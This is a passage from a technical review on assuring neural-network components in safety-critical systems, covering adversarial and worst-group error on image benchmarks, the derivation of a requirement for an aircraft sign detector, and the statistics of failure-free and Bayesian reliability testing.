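This measure takes the worst case around each image and then averages over images. A common limit for small pictures is 8/255, which means each colour value may move by at most 8 steps on its 255-step scale, or about 3%. People usually can't see the difference. Attackers don't need access to the image file. The National Academies report that stickers on real objects have fooled vision systems too. Saria and Subbaswamy treat sensitivity to small changes as a separate weakness from distribution shift, because a network that performs well on data from a new hospital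 can still change its answer after a tiny alteration.

Errors can also persist. If glare lasts for ten seconds and a camera takes ten pictures a second, the network may make the same mistake 100 times in a row. The average error per picture would be the same if those 100 mistakes were spread over a month, though a braking system could probably ignore isolated mistakes.

### Measuring all three on the same networks

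Several recent papers allow a comparison of ordinary, worst-group and adversarial error on the same networks. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) tested two network designs on three collections of small photographs. The table below covers one design, ResNet-18, and two collections, CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as cats and cars, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Some networks had standard training. Others had adversarial training, in which developers attack the network as it learns and train it to answer correctly anyway. A third method, which the paper proposes, adds more pressure to learn the classes with the most errors. The attack in the table is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods. The error figures are calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

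| Collection | Training | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst classes | Under attack, average | Under attack, worst classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 5.4% | 13.7% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.0% | 36.1% | 53.6% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with more pressure on weak classes | 17.0% | 31.9% | 49.8% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 24.8% | 46.2% | 100% | 100% |
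| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 42.8% | 70.7% | 78.2% | 97.7% |

("Worst classes" means the single worst class in CIFAR-10 and the worst tenth of the classes in CIFAR-100.)

The standard CIFAR-10 network is wrong about 1 time in 18 on ordinary pictures, more than twice as often on its worst class, and every time under attack. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of pictures in each class, so rarity cannot explain the gap between classes. Some classes are harder to classify, and in a real system rare conditions would add to the problem. The pattern is fairly consistent across networks, with cats the weakest class in 76% of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks that Shah and colleagues scored. Networks with better average resistance to attack also tended to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes.

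Another problem with adversarial error is that any measurement of it is only a minimum, since a better attack might find more failures. A quick one-step attack on the standard CIFAR-10 network produced errors on 81.4% of pictures, while stronger attacks reached 100%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes similar comparisons on 1,000 larger photographs from ImageNet. One classifier was right on 79.1% of the originals, 55.6% after one attack and 53.1% after AutoAttack.

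In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled results for 186 networks trained to resist attacks. The most resistant one on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.3% of attacked ones. Its failure rate of about one in four under attack is far above a target of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴. However, no safety system classifies these photographs, and a narrower task might be easier.

### Whether to demand the worst case

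Some inputs cannot be classified correctly by anyone, such as images from a camera covered in mud or images in which fog hides all but the outline of an object. If S contains every possible input, every camera-based system has a worst-case error of 1, and a regulator who required 0 would in effect ban all such systems.

A worst-case requirement can avoid this by covering a smaller set, as the design basis does. It can also apply to the whole system's behaviour rather than the network's output. In an example from the National Academies, a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which is safe whatever the object turns out to be. Similarly, a reactor can shut down when its sensor readings make no sense. This works only if the system can detect when it is uncertain or outside its operational domain, and the National Academies warn that a learned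 detector will also make mistakes.

Another objection is that adversarial training makes a system less accurate when nobody attacks it. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, it raised the average error from 5.4% to 16.0% and the error on the worst class from 13.7% to 36.1%. Based on the same results, it reduces the total number of mistakes only if attackers alter more than about 18% of inputs. Bunzel found a loss of accuracy across the whole field. Where the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same network design was known, the attack-resistant versions were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the task. Bunzel suggests that a business might accept a loss of 2 points as insurance but find that a loss of 10 made the product unusable.

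These results are good evidence against training every network to resist tiny changes to its pixels. They are weaker evidence against worst-case requirements in general, because the loss in average performance depends on which cases the requirement covers. Protection against altered pixels matters for a camera on a public road, and probably much less for temperature sensors inside a sealed building. Adversarial training can also either help or harm performance on rare groups. Earlier research had found that it could make networks rely more on misleading features, but Wang and colleagues showed that in some conditions it makes networks rely on them less. Their evidence is theory and artificial data, so it doesn't settle what would happen in a real system.

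An average that weights errors by their harm can make a worst-case requirement unnecessary, provided developers know how often accidents happen. If missing an accident is a million times as bad as a false alarm, they can give it a million times the loss, and even a rare accident will then dominate the average. But if their estimate of the accident's frequency is 100 times too low, its contribution to the average loss will be too, and they could accept a network that misses it. A requirement to detect the accident every time doesn't depend on the estimate. The argument for a worst-case requirement is therefore strongest for severe conditions that engineers can describe but whose frequency they don't know well. For example, engineers could require a network that monitors a reactor to detect every accident on a defined list, and limit only the average rate of false alarms, which are common enough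 to count.

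## Turning a system target into a requirement on a learned component

A safety target usually applies to a whole function, such as warning a pilot or stopping a car. The people who train a neural network need a narrower requirement that states which mistakes count and how often the network may make them. Engineers have long divided a system's target among its hardware parts, but aviation standards assign software a level of rigour instead of a failure probability, so they offer no worked method for a network. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) proposes such a method and follows a single example from the hazard to the size of the test set.

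Pai adapts his example, an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground, from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A forward-facing camera takes pictures as the aircraft taxis, and a neural network checks them for No Entry signs. When the system confirms a sign, a controller warns the crew and can also apply the brakes. Pai analyzes only the warning.

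### The hazard and the fault tree

Without a warning, an aircraft might go the wrong way along a taxiway or roll onto a road. But the crew should already be watching for signs, and the system is there in case they are distracted. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore classified a lost or faulty warning as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

Pai divides this limit among the parts using a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches down into its possible causes. If any one cause is enough to produce the event, analysts add the causes' probabilities, which is nearly exact when the probabilities are small. If several causes must occur together and are independent, analysts multiply their probabilities. Working down the tree, they assign each cause a maximum probability and check that these combine to no more than the limit at the top.

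In Pai's fault tree, the unwanted event is a faulty warning, either a false alarm or no warning when there is a sign. The causes include hardware breakdowns in the controller or the cockpit warning system, and a wrong answer from the learned component. Pai leaves out mistakes in ordinary software, following normal aviation practice. He acknowledges that giving the network a probability of error departs from that practice, but justifies it by arguing that chance enters through the images the network receives.

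Pai also corrects the original tree, which treated a missed sign as a loss of the warning function. He classes a miss as a malfunction, because a system can miss a sign even when it is switched on and in working order. This doesn't change the numbers, because both conditions have the same grade and he keeps the original shares.

The limit for the whole warning function is 4 × 10⁻³ over an average flight of four hours, and missed signs get a tenth of that, or 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, so the learned component may miss 2 × 10⁻⁴ of them, or one sign in 5,000. (Pai describes this figure as the allowance per taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs makes it an allowance per sign.)

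### From one sign to one image

The network processes several images of the sign as the aircraft approaches, so it doesn't have to recognise the sign in every one. It must work from up to 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, an aircraft covers 46 metres in the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and another 20 metres while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign. The design uses twelve images in that time, or about ten a second.

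Ordinary code then counts the detections and confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. Engineers call this a k-out-of-n rule, here with k = 6 and n = 12. The component misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images.

Let p be the chance that the network misses the sign in any one image. If p is the same for every image and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of missing the sign altogether:

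P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are the misses. When p is 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.59, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The terms for eight or more misses add very little, and the total is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance.

The total reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai requires a miss rate of no more than 0.1, which leaves a margin. On these assumptions, a network that fails on one image in ten would fail on only one sign in 20,000.

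The permitted miss rate depends heavily on the confirmation rule, as the same formula shows:

| Detections needed to confirm a sign | Highest permitted miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 0.49 |
| 5 of 12 | 0.17 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.124 |
| 7 of 12 | 0.08 |
| 12 of 12 | 0.00002 |

A rule of one detection in twelve is very attractive except for the false alarms it would cause. If the network detected a nonexistent sign in one image out of 1,000, it would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Requiring six detections prevents most of these, at least when the false detections are scattered. Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen five detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19, using a different probability formula that Pai considers poorly justified. With the binomial formula, their choice gives a 4 × 10⁻⁴ probability of missing a sign, twice the allowance.

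### How many test images

Developers can measure a network's miss rate on test images, but its true rate in use may be higher. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be. With n independent test samples, the chance that they differ by more than a tolerance ε is at most

δ = 2 · exp(−2nε²), which rearranges to n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²).

Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. A network with a miss rate of 0.1 in the test should then have a true miss rate no higher than 0.112, which is below the limit. He sets δ at 0.001. Since ln(2,000) is about 7.6 and 2 × 0.012² is 0.000288, the developers need 26,393 samples. Halving ε would quadruple that number.

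Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors, which Pai notes makes it pessimistic. He suggests that a method that assumes more, such as the normal approximation, could need fewer samples. For the same tolerance and bound, the normal approximation would need roughly 7,000 samples.

The samples must be independent and represent the conditions of use. Twelve pictures of the same sign taken within 1.2 seconds are far from independent. If each approach to a sign counts as one sample, collecting 26,393 samples at two signs per flight would take about 13,000 flights.

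### When the misses come together

The binomial formula for missed signs also assumes independence, in this case between the images in one window. Pai accepts that successive images are correlated, which violates this assumption. He argues that he uses the formula only to set requirements, which satisfy the allowance by construction, and that developers must verify the component on real, correlated sequences. He also argues that a network with random misses lies between one that is always right and one that is always wrong, so requirements based on random misses are the minimum acceptable.

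But a real network is likely to fall between missing signs at random and missing the same signs in every image, and there the requirement on single images gives little protection. In the extreme case, a network misses one sign in ten in every image of that sign and always detects the others. Its miss rate per image is 0.1, as required, but it misses 500 times as many signs as the allowance permits.

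Much weaker correlation is enough to exceed the allowance. During the window, the aircraft moves from 85 metres away to about 66, so the view hardly changes, and whatever hides the sign in the first image will probably hide it in the twelfth. Suppose glare or dirt causes the network to miss 1 sign in every 1,000 in all of that sign's images. The chance of missing a sign is then at least 10⁻³, five times the allowance, however well the network does on the other 999. The table shows this and some other cases, using Pai's formula within each group of signs.

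| Difficult signs | Miss rate per image on difficult signs | Miss rate per image on the rest | Average miss rate per image | Chance of missing a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 100 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.102 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1004 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1009 | 10.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1,000 × 10⁻⁴ |

Every case with difficult signs exceeds the allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴. A test on separate images would barely show the difference, because when glare hides 1 sign in 1,000, the average miss rate rises by 0.0009, less than a tenth of Pai's tolerance. If the network misses one in ten images of the other signs, the component can stay within the allowance only if glare completely hides no more than about 1 sign in 6,700.

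(Pai assumes a camera that works normally and captures the scene faithfully. That may exclude dirt on the lens, but it doesn't exclude a dirty sign or a low sun behind it.)

His defence therefore holds only if somebody checks the allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly, by counting missed signs instead of missed images. His requirements do include that figure. The miss rate of 0.1 is still useful to the people training the network, because a network that can't achieve it is unlikely to be good enough. But achieving it is weak evidence that the component is safe.

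### A minor hazard, and an untested network

The requirement on the network is lenient mainly because a pilot is also watching. According to *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), an earlier project on a similar detector, failures are minor if the system only assists a pilot, but the system may need one of the two strictest levels of development rigour if its output helps steer an autonomous aircraft.

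Pai's formula gives a strange answer for a more severe case, which he doesn't work through. Suppose a missed sign could be catastrophic, so that the limit was 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and missed signs kept the same share of it. The allowance would be 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sign, a million times stricter. With the same six-of-twelve rule, the permitted miss rate per image would fall only from 0.124 to 0.016. An eightfold reduction in the network's miss rate would therefore appear to make the component a million times safer, almost entirely because the formula assumes that misses are independent. In reality, the component could meet such an allowance only if fewer than 1 sign in 5 billion was hidden throughout the window.

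The example also leaves out false detections. Pai assumes that nothing on the airfield resembles a No Entry sign, and he admits that his requirements are too optimistic until he accounts for false detections. Doing so might require a stricter confirmation rule, and therefore a lower miss rate.

The paper shows how to derive a requirement from a hazard. It does not test a network, and it leaves verification and a fuller validation of the method to later work.

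### Other ways to derive the requirement

Carmakers face the same problem with fewer established numbers. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away from the road. They complain that ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard covering the limits of sensors and algorithms, recommends breaking down a vehicle's risk target into requirements on components but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on AI in vehicles, takes these component requirements as given.

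Their own starting point is a permitted rate of injuries, for situations that arise briefly and need a reaction:

injury rate = rate of the situation × chance that the system reacts wrongly × chance of a collision × chance of injury.

In an example with illustrative numbers, a system may cause at most 10⁻⁹ injuries of a given kind per hour of driving. A stationary car partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, a wrong reaction always leads to a collision, and one collision in ten causes such an injury. The system may therefore react wrongly in at most 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of these encounters. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) uses a similar division, based on an annex to ISO 21448, to derive a permitted rate of hazardous behaviour from a permitted rate of harm.

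Showing 5 × 10⁻⁷ directly would take about 2 million successful encounters, so Werling and colleagues turn to redundancy. In another example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a radar and a laser scanner) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the camera never misses the pedestrian, the radar misses once and the laser scanner misses twice. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that the car fails to brake is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Showing that directly would take about 100,000 encounters. Like Pai's example, this estimate relies on the assumption of independence. The assumption is more believable for three kinds of sensor than for twelve pictures from one camera, but heavy rain could affect all three, and the researchers present it only as a first analysis.

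Another option is to define the requirement by runs of misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.1, the chance that any given fourteen images are all misses would be 10⁻¹⁴. That figure is no use as a prediction, because a single patch of glare could cause all fourteen misses. But testers who count runs are at least looking for the failures that cause crashes.

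*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the manufacturer Leonardo Helicopters, sets error limits for networks that estimate a quantity, such as a change of course. Dalla Corte chose limits that seemed ambitious but achievable for present networks, rather than deriving them from a failure probability. The error may exceed a safety threshold in up to 10% of cases if the consequences are minor and 5% if they are major, less a margin for worse performance in use. The proposed limit for catastrophic consequences is 1%, only ten times stricter than for minor ones, whereas the aviation limits for the same two categories differ by a factor of a million. Dalla Corte relies on monitors, backups and human oversight to make up the difference. The 1% limit is hypothetical for now, because European guidance does not yet accept learned components whose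 failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

The thesis also limits the error rate within each group of conditions where the network is weak, to 15% if errors have minor consequences and 7.5% if they have major ones. If the network can't meet the limit, the developers must exclude those conditions from its operational domain or go back to training. A similar rule for Pai's sign detector would expose a network that always failed in glare, as long as glare was a separate group.

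Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how much test results depend on which unit of data is treated as independent. Their networks detect cars in laser scans, and a filter rejects any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The requirement limits the share of false detections among those that remain. Patel and Jung ran 240 tests of whether a threshold chosen under one condition, such as clear weather, would still meet the limit under another, such as rain. When they treated every scan as independent, 168 tests gave a definite answer. Only 5 did when they treated each continuous recording as one unit, which they consider correct because the scans in a recording show the same objects and weather.

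The results for single scans suggest that a threshold that meets a limit in one condition can fail to meet it in another. Some thresholds chosen in clear weather to meet a loose limit of 10% false detections exceeded that limit in rain. Thresholds that met a 1% limit in a new condition did so by also rejecting most of the correct detections, keeping at most 29%. Patel and Jung therefore want requirements on both false detections and missed cars.

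They also calculated that, even with no false detections, a 1% limit requires at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold for one condition and another 368 to test it. The validation set of nuScenes, one of the two public driving collections they used, has 150 recordings, and only 24 of those show rain in daylight.

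## How much failure-free testing a claim needs

The most direct way to show that a component meets a numerical limit on failures is to run it on realistic demands and count how often it fails. If the limit is strict, testers hope to see no failures. A short formula gives the number of consecutive successes they need, and it works for anything that either succeeds or fails, such as a relay, a program or a neural network.

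### The formula

Suppose a component fails on each demand with probability p, regardless of what happened on earlier demands. It gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, and through n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is exactly at the limit, this is the chance that the component passes the test by luck. Testers choose the largest such chance they will accept, α, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to it and take logarithms:

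n = ln(α) ÷ ln(1 − p).

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(α) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so testers need about 3/p successes. For 99% confidence they need about 4.6/p.

| Claimed limit | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² per demand | 300 | 460 | 470 |
| 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
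| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per demand | 15,000 | 23,000 | 24,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours |

Pai's limit for missed No Entry signs is 2 × 10⁻⁴. At two signs per flight, testing this directly would take about 7,500 flights. For a single computer, the best claim ONR allows is 10⁻⁴. If a simulated reactor accident takes an hour to run, ten test rigs could run the 30,000 needed in about four months. The aviation limit needs 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, so 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 340 years to support it.

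Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that the 95% means the test would have had at most a 5% chance of showing no failures if the failure rate were above the limit. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the component meets the limit. Suppose a regulator receives 100 programs, of which 10 are perfect and 90 fail slightly more than once in 1,000 demands. If each is tested on 3,000 demands, all 10 perfect programs and about 4 of the others will pass, so nearly 30% of the programs that pass do not meet the limit.

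The test also rejects good components. A program that fails once in 2,000 demands has half the failure rate that a limit of 10⁻³ allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 demands without a failure. Even a program ten times better than the limit fails the test about one time in four. Developers therefore need a failure rate well below the limit, or a longer test that tolerates some failures.

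To allow for one failure, testers replace (1 − p)ⁿ with the chance of at most one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting this to 5% gives about 4.7/p demands, 58% more than when no failures are allowed. Allowing two failures requires about 6.3/p demands.

Those figures assume that the testers chose the longer test in advance. If they plan 3,000 demands, see one failure and only then extend the test to 4,700, a component at the limit gets a second chance, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%. The figures also assume that nobody corrects the fault, since a corrected program has to start its count again from zero. Even restarting may be too generous, because the failure was evidence that the developers let faults through. If a developer makes a useless correction after each failed test, a program at the limit has a 40% chance of passing within ten tests.

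### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Two papers from 1993 argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets the strictest reliability targets. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considered a flight system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A system exactly at that limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take 114 years on average to appear, and such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

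Butler and Finelli then looked for ways around this, such as testing a program, fixing each bug, and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would reach that level after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of running. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

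Running the tests faster than real time helps only systems that receive inputs rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing to support the same 10⁻⁹, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli warned that these figures were optimistic, because slower systems usually do more work on each input and somebody has to check every answer. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so they gain nothing. A reactor's protection system is more like the systems that benefit, because it meets few demands and its limit is per demand.

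They also considered running three separately written programs and taking a majority vote. The calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently, which no feasible test can confirm at these failure rates. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Assuming independence would then give a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

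In the other paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini covered a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice. They concluded that even all the available evidence combined would often fall short of the requirements by several orders of magnitude.

Their paper is also the source that Bloomfield and Rushby cite for a simple rule about prediction. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about a component and treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief in the light of evidence, gives the probability of m more successes after n successes as

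(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1).

After 1,000 successes, the chance of another 1,000 is about 50%. Rushby applies this rule to aircraft in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*. All the aircraft of one type may fly a billion hours between them, but developers can test for perhaps 100,000. If the tests show no failure, the chance of another 100,000 hours without one is about 50%, and the chance of a billion hours without one is about 1 in 10,000.

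A short failure-free test adds very little to an assessor's confidence, so an assessor who starts with a favourable opinion will end with much the same one. Suppose an assessor thinks a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵ per hour. At the higher rate, the system would still pass a 1,000-hour test 99% of the time, so a pass should raise the assessor's confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to 50.25%. Anyone who is 99% confident in the lower rate after such a test must have been almost as confident before it.

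Past operation can supply many more hours than a test, but still too few to show that a system meets the aviation limit. A fleet that flies 50 million hours over its whole life without a catastrophe supports a claim of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 60 times the limit for a single failure condition.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed the argument and thought it still held, but they objected to readers who had taken it to set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for all software. How much an operator can claim depends on the system and on how much testing the operator can do, and they called it absurd to apply the same limit to everything. Faster computers had already made very long simulated tests practical. Requirements had also become stricter. Sizewell B's protection as a whole needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ on demand, while the proposed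 UK version of the EPR, a newer reactor design, needed 10⁻⁹.

They also disagreed with people who used the 1993 papers to defend aviation's practice of grading software by rigour alone. Because nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ in advance, they argued for saying openly how much confidence the evidence supports. Society could then decide whether to accept a less demanding requirement, at least in a system's early years, or do without the system.

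### Starting from a belief that there are no faults

Developers of critical software also inspect and analyse the program, which gives some reason to think that it contains no dangerous faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that belief with test results. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires the assessor to state a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can justify. In the conservative method, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) was among the first papers to take this approach.

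Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, give the version in which the assessor states a single number, P, the probability that the software is free of faults. If it is, it will never fail. If it isn't, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability q. After n demands without failure, the probability of m more is

[P + (1 − P) · (1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [P + (1 − P) · (1 − q)ⁿ].

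The denominator is the chance of getting through the test without failure, and the numerator is the chance of getting through both the test and the future demands without failure. The method uses the value of q that makes the result lowest. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that this is also the worst case if the assessor spreads the 1 − P over many possible values of q.

The worst q is small enough for faulty software to have a fair chance of passing the test, but large enough for it to fail later. If faulty software failed on every demand, a single success would prove that the software being tested had no faults. If faulty software hardly ever failed, its faults would do little harm.

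With P = 0.9, 1,000 successful tests and 100 future demands, the formula gives its lowest result when q is about 1 in 1,000. Software with that failure probability has a 37% chance of passing the 1,000 tests and a 33% chance of getting through all 1,100 demands. The result is (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.333) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368), or 99.6%. An assessor who started with no opinion would get 91%.

The table gives the lowest probability of no failure for other cases, calculated from the same formula.

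| Starting belief | Future demands: a tenth of the number tested | The same number | Ten times the number | 100 times the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 91% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% sure of no faults | 97.4% | 83% | 60% | 52% |
| 90% sure of no faults | 99.6% | 97.4% | 93% | 90.5% |
| 99% sure of no faults | 99.96% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The prediction never drops below P, however far ahead it goes. In the last column, nearly all the confidence comes from the starting belief rather than the tests.

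For a single future demand, the result is a worst-case probability of failure on demand. Reducing it to 10⁻⁴ takes about 10,000 successful tests with no opinion, 2,800 with P at 0.5, and 390 with P at 0.9. These are average predictions, so they aren't directly comparable with the 30,000 demands needed for 95% confidence. If an assessor sets P at 0.9 when the evidence justifies only 0.5, and so runs just 390 tests, the worst-case failure probability is about 7 × 10⁻⁴, seven times the target.

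Rushby argues that 90% confidence that an aircraft type has no dangerous faults isn't enough by itself, because if regulators approved ten types on that basis, they should expect one to have such faults. Tests and early flights also have to show that even a faulty type would probably survive for a while. This is easier to show because a new type has only a few aircraft in service. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the first year might involve 100,000 flying hours, and that 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to cover them, given strong prior assurance. The hours flown in the first year then support a prediction for the second, when more aircraft are flying.

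In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the method to software that has already failed some of its tests and to assessors who can say more about the likely failure probability. They stress that a starting belief that is pessimistic for one prediction can be optimistic for another, so an assessor who works out the worst q for the next 100 demands can't safely reuse it for the next 10,000.

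### Whether a neural network can be "probably fault-free"

The method does not help if P is zero. Software that certainly has faults might have any failure probability, and in the worst case it fails almost at once. So assessors can use this version of the method on a learned component only if they can justify some belief that it is free of faults.

Strigini and Povyakalo describe two kinds of evidence that conventional software may be free of faults. One is that the same developers used the same process on similar products, which then ran for years without failure. The other is experience showing that the checks catch a known, high share of faults, so that few programs would still contain any afterwards. Both depend on the product being simple enough to get right. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) apply the idea to software that is "sufficiently simple" to be "possibly perfect".

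A large image-recognition network is not simple in this sense, and its developers have usually seen it make mistakes. Rushby adds that confidence in the absence of faults usually rests on requirements and a visible design, which a machine-learned system lacks. Bloomfield and Rushby think this kind of inference may not apply to learned components.

One reply is that Strigini and Povyakalo count only faults that would break a safety requirement in the intended use. Pai's network may miss a sign in one image out of ten, but ordinary code combines twelve images, so the complete component might still never miss a sign. In principle, the component could be free of such faults even though the network makes mistakes. But claiming this would require a reason to believe that nothing ever hides a sign for long enough to make the component miss it.

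Zhao, Salako and colleagues ask the assessor for a probability that the failure rate is below some engineering goal, rather than zero. This weaker belief may be easier to defend. For driverless cars, they suggest that this confidence could come mainly from a safety subsystem that stops the car and may not need machine learning. Developers could analyse such a subsystem by conventional methods. The belief would then be about the conventional code guarding the network, which seems a more promising basis for confidence than the network itself. A very small network might be an exception if mathematicians could prove its output correct for every input in its domain.

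### What the count takes for granted

All these calculations assume that the test demands are independent and resemble those in use, that somebody judges each result correctly, and that the system stays the same. These assumptions are somewhat hard to satisfy for any software, and each is harder to satisfy for learned components.

Test demands represent actual use only if testers draw them from the operational profile. This is established practice for conventional software, but in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) described it as "still in its infancy" for machine learning. They knew of only two recent studies that explicitly took the profile into account. One difficulty is that a camera's profile is a distribution over images, which is much harder to write down than a list of plant faults and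 their frequencies.

Independence fails when demands come in groups, like the laser scans from one recording in Patel and Jung's study. If a test uses 30,000 images from only 100 recordings, and the network tends to get all the images in a recording right or all of them wrong, the test supports a claimed failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻², not 10⁻⁴. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work on a model in which each result may depend on the one before. In that model, even small departures from independence significantly affected conservative predictions.

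Correct judgement matters more as tests get longer. A judge who overlooks half of all failures doubles the number of successes needed, and one who overlooks a whole class of failures makes the test worthless for that class. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that once computers can run millions of simulated tests, the main doubt shifts from the number of tests to whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are right. This doubt is greater for a learned component without a complete specification, because the right answer may be a person's opinion of, for example, a blurred image.

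Sometimes nobody can observe whether a system's decision was right. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a driverless car's next move or intervenes. If it allows the move, later events may show whether that was right. If it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, including how other drivers would have reacted, and the answer depends on their model.

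The same study covers logs that record failures but not their type. For example, a log might record four failures in 50,000 decisions. If all four were needless interventions, the data support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses a danger in no more than about 6 in 100,000 decisions. If all four were missed dangers, the figure is about 18 in 100,000. Salako and Muhammad found that attempts to make cautious assumptions about the missing details could still lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

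Retraining a learned component breaks the remaining assumption, that the system stays the same. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that a constant failure rate may still be a reasonable approximation for a driverless car if an unchanging safety subsystem determines most of its reliability. When the car changes substantially, they combine evidence from before and after, but the assessor must justify a belief about how the two failure rates are related.

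### Driverless cars

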